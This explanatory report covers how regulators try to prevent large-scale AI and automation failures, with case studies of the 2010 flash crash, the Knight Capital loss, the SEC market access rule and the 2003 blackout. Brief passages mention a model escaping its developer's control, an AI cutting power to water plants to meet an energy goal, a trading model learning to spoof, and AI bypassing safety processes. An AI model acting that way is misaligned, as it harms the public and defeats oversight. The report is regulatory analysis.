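# Regulating AI applications in industry to prevent large-scale failures

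## Oversight of AI applications and the failures it is meant to prevent

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) in industry through rules for the AI systems that companies, hospitals and utilities use. Banks use such systems to detect fraud, hospitals to read scans and taxi companies to drive cars. Most of their errors are small, such as a blocked payment that should have gone through or a false reading that a radiologist notices. Some rules are meant to prevent rarer failures that spread to many people or cannot be undone. Regulators wrote some of these rules for earlier automation, such as aircraft controls, and now apply them to AI or use them as a model.

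About a quarter of American firms use AI in some form. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used it in any business function in the previous two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 19.8% in the collection period ending 3 May 2026, with 33.9% in finance and insurance and 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. For 21 September to 4 October, the share was 24.6% nationally and 27.6% in health care and social assistance, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. The next two readings, 24.2% and 25.0%, are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones because an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*,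 2026).

These figures measure how far AI has spread but are a poor guide to how much depends on it. A firm that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that lets a program approve loans. Large firms also count no more than small ones. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32% when it weighted firms by employment.

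### Models, applications, providers and deployers

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model on a vast amount of text. The result is a general-purpose model, which other companies can build into many different products. A software company buys access to the model and builds a program that reads a patient's chart and proposes a drug dose. This program is an AI application, meaning an AI system put to a particular use. It contains the model, a table of drugs, a link to the patient records and a screen on which a doctor accepts or rejects the dose. A hospital then installs the application.

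The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines the parties' roles. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. So the laboratory is the model's provider, the software company is the application's provider, and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that commissions its own dosing program and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

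Each party knows something the others do not. The laboratory can correct a weakness in the model but has never seen the drug table, while the hospital knows its patients but cannot inspect the model. This is one reason lawmakers disagree about whether to regulate models or their uses.

If the program also used the hospital's other software to order the drug and book the follow-up visit, it would be an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

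### Where a failure becomes large

A large-scale failure harms many people or organisations at once, or disables a service they depend on. Legislators who want to attach duties to such failures have to set a threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most powerful models, sets one in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

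The threshold of 50 people is a political judgement. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set it at more than 100, with the same $1 billion financial threshold. The final definition also requires the incident to involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A dosing program that killed 60 patients because of a wrong entry in its drug table would exceed the threshold but fall outside the definition.

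European law sets a much lower threshold for a "serious incident". Under the European Commission text, one death qualifies, as does serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. Disruption to critical infrastructure, however, must be both serious and irreversible, which may exclude a power cut that engineers repair within a day.

### How a local fault spreads

If a dosing program misreads the unit of one drug, it does so in every hospital that runs the same version, because the copies are identical. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many copies or users of a system fail at the same time from one shared cause. General-purpose models can spread such failures more widely, since products that look unrelated may contain the same model. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) compares this situation to cybersecurity, where a single vulnerability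 in a widely used software framework led in 2017 to a breach of 143 million consumers' financial records.

A fast system leaves people no time to stop it after the first few errors. A clerk who enters wrong prices may make a few dozen mistakes before a colleague notices, while a program that sends 1,000 orders a second will have sent 60,000 within a minute. Kolt doubts that human supervision, the usual answer, can keep up, and estimates that having people oversee systems at large scale and high speed would take prohibitive resources.

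One AI system's failure can harm organisations whose own systems are working correctly. Kolt imagines an AI system that is told to reduce energy use at water treatment plants and does so by cutting off their power. Hospitals in the same city would then lose clean water even though their own software had not failed. This kind of dependence is hard to see from inside any one organisation, because a hospital's engineers test the hospital's systems and not the water company's.

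Reliance on a few shared suppliers can do similar damage even when no product is defective. A bank's fraud filter, an airline's booking assistant and a hospital's dosing program may share no code, but if all three use the same company's model, they will all stop when that company has an outage. Switching suppliers during the outage is seldom practical, particularly if every other customer is trying to do the same.

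An attacker who finds one weakness in a shared program can use it against every customer on the same day. People can also turn a useful system to harmful purposes. Kolt cites researchers who adapted machine-learning models built for drug discovery and obtained designs for 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. The example shows how fast a model can produce harmful designs, but not how hard it would be to make the substances. A stolen model, unlike hazardous chemicals or industrial equipment, costs almost nothing to copy.

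Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what its designers intend. Kolt divides the problem into choosing the right goal and making sure the system pursues it. Success at both would prevent the failure at the water plants but not the others. If someone has typed a wrong figure into its drug table, a perfectly aligned dosing program will still propose a wrong dose, and it will do so quickly and in every hospital. It will also stop working when its supplier's data centre does. Two trading programs can each do what their owners intend and still drive a price down together. A thief who copies an aligned model can retrain it to pursue a different goal.

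Kolt uses the word "alignment" more broadly. He counts it as an alignment problem when a coding assistant that is given buggy code writes more buggy code. Better alignment in this sense would also remove some shared defects, but outages, wrong data and the dependence of one system on another would remain.

### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance every year of the same dosing error. If the errors are independent, because each hospital has its own program and its own staff to check it, an average of 10 hospitals will fail each year. The actual number will be between 4 and 16 in about 96 years out of 100. The chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

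If all 1,000 hospitals instead run the same program, which has a 1% chance each year of developing the error, the expected number of hospital failures per year is still 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. But on average, no hospital fails in 99 years out of 100, and all of them fail in the remaining year. The expected number is also 10 in the intermediate case, where ten different programs each serve 100 hospitals.

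| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance of a year with none | Chance that all 1,000 fail in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent programs | 10 | 0.004% | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10 programs, 100 hospitals each | 10 | 90.4% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 shared program | 10 | 99% | 1% |

A regulator who compares only averages will miss a difference between the rows that matters to patients. When ten hospitals have to switch off a program, they can borrow staff from their neighbours and send urgent cases to them, but when 1,000 hospitals have to do so at once, they have no unaffected neighbours to ask. The shared program has a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure, so a regulator can learn little about the risk from a decade without one.

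Shared software also has advantages. One well-funded company can test a program more thoroughly than 1,000 hospitals could, and one correction repairs every copy. If better testing cut the yearly chance of the error from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of failures would fall from ten a year to one. But that 0.1% would be the chance of the software failing at all 1,000 hospitals at once, so whether sharing it is better overall depends on how much worse 1,000 simultaneous failures are than 1,000 scattered ones.

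### Kolt's argument that law neglects the extremes

Kolt argues that lawmakers have focused on the harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring and privacy breaches, and have neglected rare but extremely severe outcomes. He calls these "algorithmic black swans", after Nassim Taleb's term for events that lie outside normal expectations, have an extreme impact and seem explicable only in hindsight.

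He attributes this partly to people's general habit of overlooking rare disasters, and conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss whatever seems improbable or is hard to measure. He does not expect the market to compensate, because laboratories compete to release the most capable system, and one that slows down for safety may fall behind. Laboratories also avoid most of the losses from a failure. If a coding assistant introduces security holes, the people who suffer most are the users of the finished software, who may never have heard of the assistant and will struggle to trace their losses to its developer. Each user may lose too little to sue, even though the total may exceed what any company or insurer could pay.

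Kolt then examines the American and European proposals of the time and finds three gaps. The first concerns general-purpose models. The draft of the EU AI Act he read released a provider from the duties for high-risk systems if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses. The draft could also shift responsibility to whoever substantially modified the model, often a smaller organisation with less ability to test it. The second gap concerns misuse. The draft exempted systems developed for scientific research, although thieves or terrorists could misuse those systems too. The third is gradual damage to institutions, for instance by algorithms that steer people towards more extreme views. Kolt traces this gap to the draft's origin in product-safety law, which focuses on harm to individual consumers.

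His remedy is five principles for regulators. They should:

- try to anticipate large-scale harm, which includes gathering information early, before a technology has become too entrenched to change;
- use several different strategies whose failures are uncorrelated, the reasoning of the hospital example applied to the rules themselves;
- choose methods that still work as systems multiply, including automated auditing;
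- test new rules against old ones;
- give more weight to the worst case when they compare costs and benefits.

Later legislation has made some of the criticism outdated. The AI Act as adopted defines a systemic risk of general-purpose models, which can be "propagated at scale across the value chain" (European Commission text), and California's definition names weapons and cyberattacks. The account of incentives remains more convincing because it does not depend on the draft.

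The term "black swan" fits some of the cases badly. Nobody can predict when the same error will occur in 1,000 hospitals, but that kind of event is easy to foresee, and regulators can prepare for it without a theory of the unforeseeable. This distinction matters most for the principle about worst cases. Kolt draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers the maximin rule (choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad) generally unsuitable for public policy but useful where nobody can assign probabilities. If the chance of a failure is known to be 1%, a regulator can weigh expected harms and benefits as usual, provided that it counts the full harm of many systems failing at once. Kolt's case for giving extra weight to the worst outcome is much stronger if the true chance might be 1% or a thousandth of that, and no evidence could settle which. He rejects putting safety above everything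 else, since going without a useful system has downsides too.

### The regulator's tools

The same few instruments recur from one industry to another.

- Approval before use keeps a product out of service until a regulator or an authorised body has accepted evidence of its safety.
- Self-certification lets the maker declare that its product meets the rules, and the regulator checks afterwards.
- Change control determines which modifications a maker may make to an accepted system without a new review.
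- An operating restriction limits where, when or at what scale a system may run.
- Incident reporting obliges a company to tell a regulator about specified failures within a set time, such as the 15 days that California allows for most critical safety incidents.
- Monitoring after sale requires the provider to collect experience from users and correct what goes wrong.
- A recall returns a system to its provider or takes it out of service.
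- Fines and liability make a company pay for a breach or for the harm that followed.

These measures differ considerably in how well they protect against a common-mode failure. Approval and change control can catch the shared error before it reaches anyone. An operating restriction limits how many hospitals a new version can harm before someone discovers the fault. Incident reporting helps when hospitals encounter the error one after another, because later hospitals can learn from earlier ones, but it comes too late if they all encounter it at once. The threat of a fine can change what a company does beforehand, but raising the fine beyond what the company can pay adds no further deterrence.

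Legislators also have to decide which applications need stricter rules. The EU reserves its strictest duties short of a ban for high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes listed in the law or in products the EU already regulates. In the United States, legislators must also consider which level of government may act, since federal law can displace state law, an effect called preemption.

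## Automated share trading and the Knight Capital loss of 2012

By 2010, programs generated much of the trading on American stock exchanges and sent their orders within milliseconds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, adopted its main rule on such trading in November 2010. A market crash six months earlier and a broker's near-ruin two years later show what this kind of rule can do. Both events centred on an earlier kind of automation, programs that followed written instructions and did not learn from data.

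### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. E-minis track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly the sale went. This account comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

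The 9% rule made the program respond to trading it had set off itself. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within fractions of a second. Their reselling increased the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If the volume rises to 80,000, it tries to sell 7,200, even if demand has not grown. This increase is close to the real one. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

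In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the price fell by 5.1%. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard activates when pending stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once a price falls to a given level) would cause trades outside a permitted range. IFM (2011), an educational foundation for the futures industry, explained that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

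CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credits the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in that conclusion, and a single event is not enough to establish what prices would have done without the pause. Still, Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening, because a pause stops traders from racing to sell ahead of one another. They found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last buy orders before slower sellers could reach them. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, others in the market doubted the official explanation altogether. The exchange could stop the fall without settling that dispute because the safeguard responded to prices and orders, regardless of who was selling.

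The pause covered only the futures, and many shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' 2:40 prices.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had to update SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that was due to start on 1 August 2012. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to a series of small decisions made over nine years.

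Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. The function had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. For the 2012 update, programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete the old code so that the flag would start the new function instead.

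From 27 July, Knight installed the update on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails, each with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

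When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders after Knight had already filled the customers' requests. From 212 customer orders, it produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

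Senior staff could see a large position building up, but their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits that applied. It also lagged when trading volume was high. Technicians searched for the fault while the system continued to trade, and in one attempt to fix it they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

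By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors paid or received distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

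### What a limit would have saved

Knight's loss of $460 million averages about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. Its unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and short sales, so they grew by an average of $148 million a minute. The final loss was 6.9% of the positions' total value.

These averages give a rough estimate of what an automatic limit on the total position would have saved.

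| Limit | Time until trading stops | Loss at 6.9% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million | $459.9 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $6.9 million | $453 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million | $391 million |

The estimate assumes that the position grew steadily and that losses would have been proportional to its size. A smaller position would probably have moved prices less, so the losses in the first two rows may be overestimates.

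Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the stray positions accumulated, but it had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. A limit of that size for the whole firm would have been useless, since a broker with a tenth of the market would reach it almost at once in normal business. But even a firm-wide limit of $1 billion would have prevented about 85% of the loss. No employee could have stopped the orders by hand as quickly as the limits in the first two rows of the table, and matching the third would have required someone to recognise the problem and disconnect the router in under seven minutes.

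### The market access rule

The SEC had described a similar accident two years earlier. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's trades averaged nearly 1,500 a second.

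Only brokers and dealers can be members of an American stock exchange, so other investors must trade through them. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code without any check, an arrangement known as "naked" access. The rule ended this practice. It works as follows:

1. The broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and records its reasons.
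2. Before an order leaves for the exchange, an automatic check rejects it if it would take the customer or the broker over the limit.
3. Further checks reject orders with an implausible price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates. They should catch a clerk who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and types 2 shares at $2,000.
4. The system also blocks trades that the law forbids and gives surveillance staff an immediate report of every completed trade.
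5. The broker reviews the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies that they comply.

The second check counts orders when the broker sends them, before they lead to trades. Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit has completed $200,000 of purchases and has $700,000 of orders waiting. A new order for $150,000 would bring the total to $1.05 million, so the system must reject it. Some trading strategies complete only a small share of their orders, so the SEC allows brokers to count waiting orders at less than their full value if a reasonable model supports the discount. If only a tenth of this customer's orders usually led to trades, the broker might count the $850,000 of orders as $85,000, for a total of $285,000, and accept the new one. The discount can be wrong during a malfunction or a crash, which can change the usual proportion.

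The broker must have "direct and exclusive" control of the checks. It may buy the software from another company, but not from the customer or the customer's affiliates, and only the broker may adjust a limit during the day. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled its own limits would be policing itself. As an exception, another registered broker may handle some legal checks, such as surveillance for fraud, if it knows the final customer better, but the broker with access to the exchange remains responsible.

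These checks compare the price, size and running total of a program's orders with limits that a person chose beforehand. Neither the broker nor the SEC needs to understand why the program places an order, so a trading firm can keep its strategy secret. The checks work equally well if the firm's own engineers cannot explain the program.

The position of a check in a trading system matters as much as the limits it applies. Knight had controls in its customer interface and its order management system, but orders passed through both before reaching SMARS, where the fault arose. The SEC concluded that Knight needed a control immediately before orders left for the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This comparison would have exposed the fault even if no one knew that Power Peg existed.

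### Price bands, halts and European duties

Limits on individual brokers do not stop a fall involving many brokers. After the 2010 crash, the SEC told Congress it was working with exchanges on pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far. A more precise system, limit up-limit down, followed in 2013. It sets a band around each share's average price over the preceding five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies, and exchanges may not execute trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

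Market-wide halts stop trading in all shares at once. Under thresholds that also took effect in 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, unless the fall comes late in the afternoon, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. These halts address the weakness of the five-second pause in 2010, which stopped trading in the futures but not in shares. CME Group had asked regulators for uniform price limits across shares and the products based on them.

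Price bands and trading halts protect prices, but a broker can still ruin itself while prices stay within the bands. The European Union's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive and a detailed 2017 regulation also place duties on the trading firm. The firm must test a trading algorithm before first using or substantially updating it, in an environment separate from live trading. It must then introduce the algorithm under preset limits, for example on the value of its orders or the number of exchanges it can reach. The firm's annual review must include a test with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months.

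A European firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange immediately, a function often called a kill switch. Knight's technicians had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and they tried to repair it instead. A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, and Knight's orders were being executed very quickly, so it would have helped only if someone had used it early.

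The testing duty is more intrusive for firms than the American checks. It could also have prevented the loss at Knight, but only if the tests had covered the code actually installed on all eight servers, because a test of the new code alone would have found nothing wrong.

### What the limits miss

The market access rule had applied to Knight for a year when the accident happened. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them sufficient, but it had not considered that SMARS might malfunction. Five months before the accident, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that the rule required him to certify something different. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it had corrected only that problem. A rule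 that relies on self-certification can fail in this way when a firm does not know its own weaknesses.

Brokers also choose their own limits. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves the amount to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", although the broker must be able to justify it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that examines American brokers, reported in *Market Access Rule* that some brokers had set unreasonable limits and some had relied on other companies' controls without understanding them.

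The rule would not have stopped the sale that began the 2010 crash, because it covers securities and not ordinary futures. Even a similar rule for futures might have let the sale through, since the fund company intended to sell $4.1 billion of contracts and presumably could afford to. The harm came from the pace of the sale and the reactions of other trading programs. Firms can each stay within their limits while their combined orders push a price down, particularly if their trading models behave alike.

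### Cost and the traders' objections

Nearly all of the 47 letters that the SEC received on its proposal supported its aim, and the complaints were about cost and speed. The SEC estimated that buying controls from an outside supplier would cost $96,000 a year for a broker with two connections to each of two exchanges. One firm said that suppliers would charge more than $1 million a year, and another estimated over $2 million. The SEC accepted that some brokers would pay such sums but kept its lower averages because it believed that most already had adequate or nearly adequate controls.

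Checks also delay orders, which matters to firms that compete over microseconds. Markets Media, a trade publication, reported that specialised chips can perform the checks with almost no delay. It also quoted a concern that firms racing for speed will tend to make the checks as quick, and therefore as simple, as possible. Other critics warned that small trading firms would lose the discounts they got by sending orders through a larger broker, or that limits on waiting orders would reduce the number of buyers and sellers in the market. The SEC responded to this last concern with its allowance for orders unlikely to lead to trades.

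Some brokers wanted the exchanges to do the checking, so that every order would face the same test. The SEC allowed brokers to use an exchange's tools but left the responsibility with the broker. Relying on these tools can restrict customers. A broker that uses separate checks at five exchanges may have to divide a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 for each exchange, and the customer cannot transfer any unused part of one exchange's limit to another.

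*SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, PolicyRisk's summary of a 2025 SEC notice, gives a more recent estimate. Each of 500 brokers would spend 160 hours a year, at a total internal cost of about $35.8 million a year. Knight's loss alone would cover almost 13 years of that cost. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of the rule, since the estimate covers staff time but leaves out slower trading and any business that firms gave up.

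### Machine learning

American securities regulators have not written a separate version of these controls for machine learning. SEC staff have said that the checks apply to every order, whether a trader types it or a computer generates it, so an order from a trained model must pass the same limits as one from a conventional program. FINRA took a similar position on generative AI in its 2025 and 2026 oversight reports, which describe its rules as technology-neutral. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal that would have created special duties for brokers who use predictive technologies when dealing with investors.

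This approach suits limits on orders better than testing. A position limit of $100 million works the same way whatever method the program uses to choose trades. But European firms have to decide when a change to an algorithm is substantial enough to require new tests. This is fairly easy when a programmer rewrites an instruction. Retraining a model on last month's prices, however, may change its behaviour considerably without any change to the surrounding code, and the old test results may then be a poor guide to how the model will trade.

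Trained models could also cause harm without exceeding any limit. A model rewarded only for profit might learn to manipulate the market by placing orders that mislead other traders and canceling those orders before anyone accepts them. Each order could have a normal price and a modest size, so the broker would have to find the pattern through its surveillance of past trading. The SEC requires this surveillance to be timely, but it does not have to be immediate.

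## Power grids and the North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. As at Knight Capital, conventional software was part of the problem, in this case the alarm program in an Ohio control room. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary then, but Congress made them binding two years later, and utilities must now meet them as they bring AI into their control rooms.

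### The silent alarm

Grid operators cannot watch thousands of measurements at once, so they rely on alarms that sound or flash when a line disconnects or a voltage leaves its permitted range. The American and Canadian governments ordered an inquiry the day after the blackout. The resulting report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), describes in detail how the alarms failed.

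The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., its alarm program stalled while processing a single event. New data piled up and the program issued no more alarms, although the rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy had not set up a warning to tell operators if the alarm program itself failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally.

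When the main server failed at 2:41, its programs moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program moved in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-mode failure, since the same fault affected both servers. Automatic messages alerted the computer staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08 and thought they had solved the problem. They did not tell the operators about the failure or ask them whether the alarms were working again. An operator first reported the trouble to the computer staff at 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the last alarm.

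### From overgrown trees to a cascade

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's main transmission lines touched trees and disconnected. Power lines sag as they heat up, but all three were carrying less than their emergency ratings, and the Task Force blamed the height of the trees. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, including smaller ones that then began to fail.

| Line | Time lost | Load as a share of emergency rating | Reason |
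|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 3:05 | 44% | Tree |
| Hanna–Juniper | 3:32 | 88% | Tree |
| Star–South Canton | 3:41 | 93% | Tree |
| Sammis–Star | 4:06 | About 120% | Relay reacted to overload as if to a short circuit |

A protective relay disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit. The relay on Sammis–Star detected short circuits by dividing the line's voltage by its current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so this ratio drops sharply. But a severe overload has a similar effect. With the voltage at 90.8% of normal and the current at 120% of the line's rating, the ratio is 0.908 ÷ 1.20, or about 76% of its value at normal voltage and full rated current. The relay therefore disconnected the line, although there was no short circuit on it.

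Sammis–Star was the last line FirstEnergy could have saved in time to avoid a wider blackout. After it failed, power surged through Michigan, New York and Ontario to reach customers in northern Ohio, and relays along the way treated the surges as faults. By 4:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Some areas kept their power because they had separated from the unstable part of the grid and had enough generation of their own. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers when the grid's frequency or voltage falls too far, also helped in several places.

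### Software and the other causes

The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not studied how vulnerable the Cleveland–Akron area was to a collapse in voltage.
- FirstEnergy did not understand the state of its grid that afternoon. The alarm failure belongs here, together with the lack of backup monitoring and the poor communication between computer staff and operators.
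- FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines.
- The organisations that coordinated the regional grid failed to give useful help in time.

The software fault disabled the alarms but did not disconnect any lines. At 3:05, just before the Harding–Chamberlin line disconnected, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Working alarms would have given the operators about an hour to respond to the loss of that line. They might not have used that hour well, because they had no simulator training for emergencies and FirstEnergy did not routinely analyse what would happen if another line failed.

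The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated FirstEnergy's part of the grid, should have provided a second check on it. But MISO's analysis tools were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 4:04 p.m., for reasons unrelated to the failure that left FirstEnergy's control room unable to monitor the grid that afternoon. A MISO analyst had switched off the tools' automatic updates to correct a data problem, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 2:40, but missing information about a line in another utility's area then kept the tools from working.

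### How the standards became binding

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, already had a rule that a utility must run its grid so that it could withstand the loss of any single line or power plant. After such a loss, the utility had 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. FirstEnergy lost its first line at 3:05, so it had until 3:35. By then it had lost a second line, and its operators didn't know about either loss.

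NERC identified seven violations of its standards by FirstEnergy and the regional coordinators, but it had no power to punish them. Its members voted on the standards, and a company that failed an audit did not have to correct anything. Some standards were vague enough to permit inadequate practices, and NERC had no standard for clearing vegetation. FirstEnergy cleared it on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry, but the Task Force concluded that the normal practice was too weak, so a standard based on what most utilities did would have changed little.

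The Task Force's main recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with substantial penalties. It also wanted NERC funded in a way that would keep it independent of the companies it oversees, according to the press release quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*.

Congress created the binding system in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, certified NERC in 2006 as the body in charge of reliability standards, as NERC noted in comments to the Department of Energy on AI. NERC has since changed "Council" in its name to "Corporation". The system works as follows:

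1. NERC develops a standard with the industry and submits it to FERC.
2. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It can order NERC to address a particular subject, but it does not write the standard itself.
3. NERC and its regional bodies check whether companies comply and can fine those that do not, subject to review by FERC. FERC can also impose penalties on its own initiative.
4. A penalty must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to correct it.

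The first standards became binding in 2007. Current standards address two of the problems from 2003 by requiring utilities to keep vegetation away from major transmission lines and to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm program fails. The threat of a fine can persuade a company to pay for such precautions, but it could not have made FirstEnergy's operators respond to a failure they did not know about.

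It is hard to establish whether the grid has become more reliable as a result. Major blackouts are so rare that several years without one are weak evidence, and the power plants and customers on the grid have changed too. Binding standards did not prevent the Texas power cuts of February 2021. Record cold drove demand there to 69 gigawatts, above the 67 gigawatts that *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) lists for an extreme winter peak.

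NERC expects the risks to grow. POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* reports that NERC's latest ten-year assessment projects summer peak demand could rise by 224 gigawatts and outpace new supply. A utility could comply with every rule on trees and alarms and still run short of power. The case for binding standards therefore rests more on the failure of the voluntary ones than on measured improvement since.

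### AI in grids and other physical plant

Energy companies have used some form of AI for decades, as Kroposki points out. Forecasting is a common use. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes forecasting and programs that give operators recommendations in real time. Maintenance programs look for signs that a transformer or pump is about to fail. In direct control, a program moves a switch or valve without human approval. People can often correct a poor demand forecast hours before it matters, but a wrong command to a valve may take effect at once.

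Operators have good reason to want such help, because ordinary weather can set off a great many alarms. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied AI partly as a remedy for data overload and the growing mental load on operators. A program that combined FirstEnergy's measurements with reports from its neighbours might have recognised the danger early in the afternoon of the blackout. But operators can come to depend on such programs. A New York audit of utilities' AI use cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

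The main official advice on these uses is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published it in December 2025 with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance asks operators of critical infrastructure to:

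- understand the particular risks of AI and educate their staff about them;
- assess whether they have a business need for AI in the plant;
- set up governance and keep monitoring how the AI performs;
- build in human oversight and failsafe measures.

The risks CISA lists include models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. Drift can occur when a plant changes and the model's training data no longer represent it.

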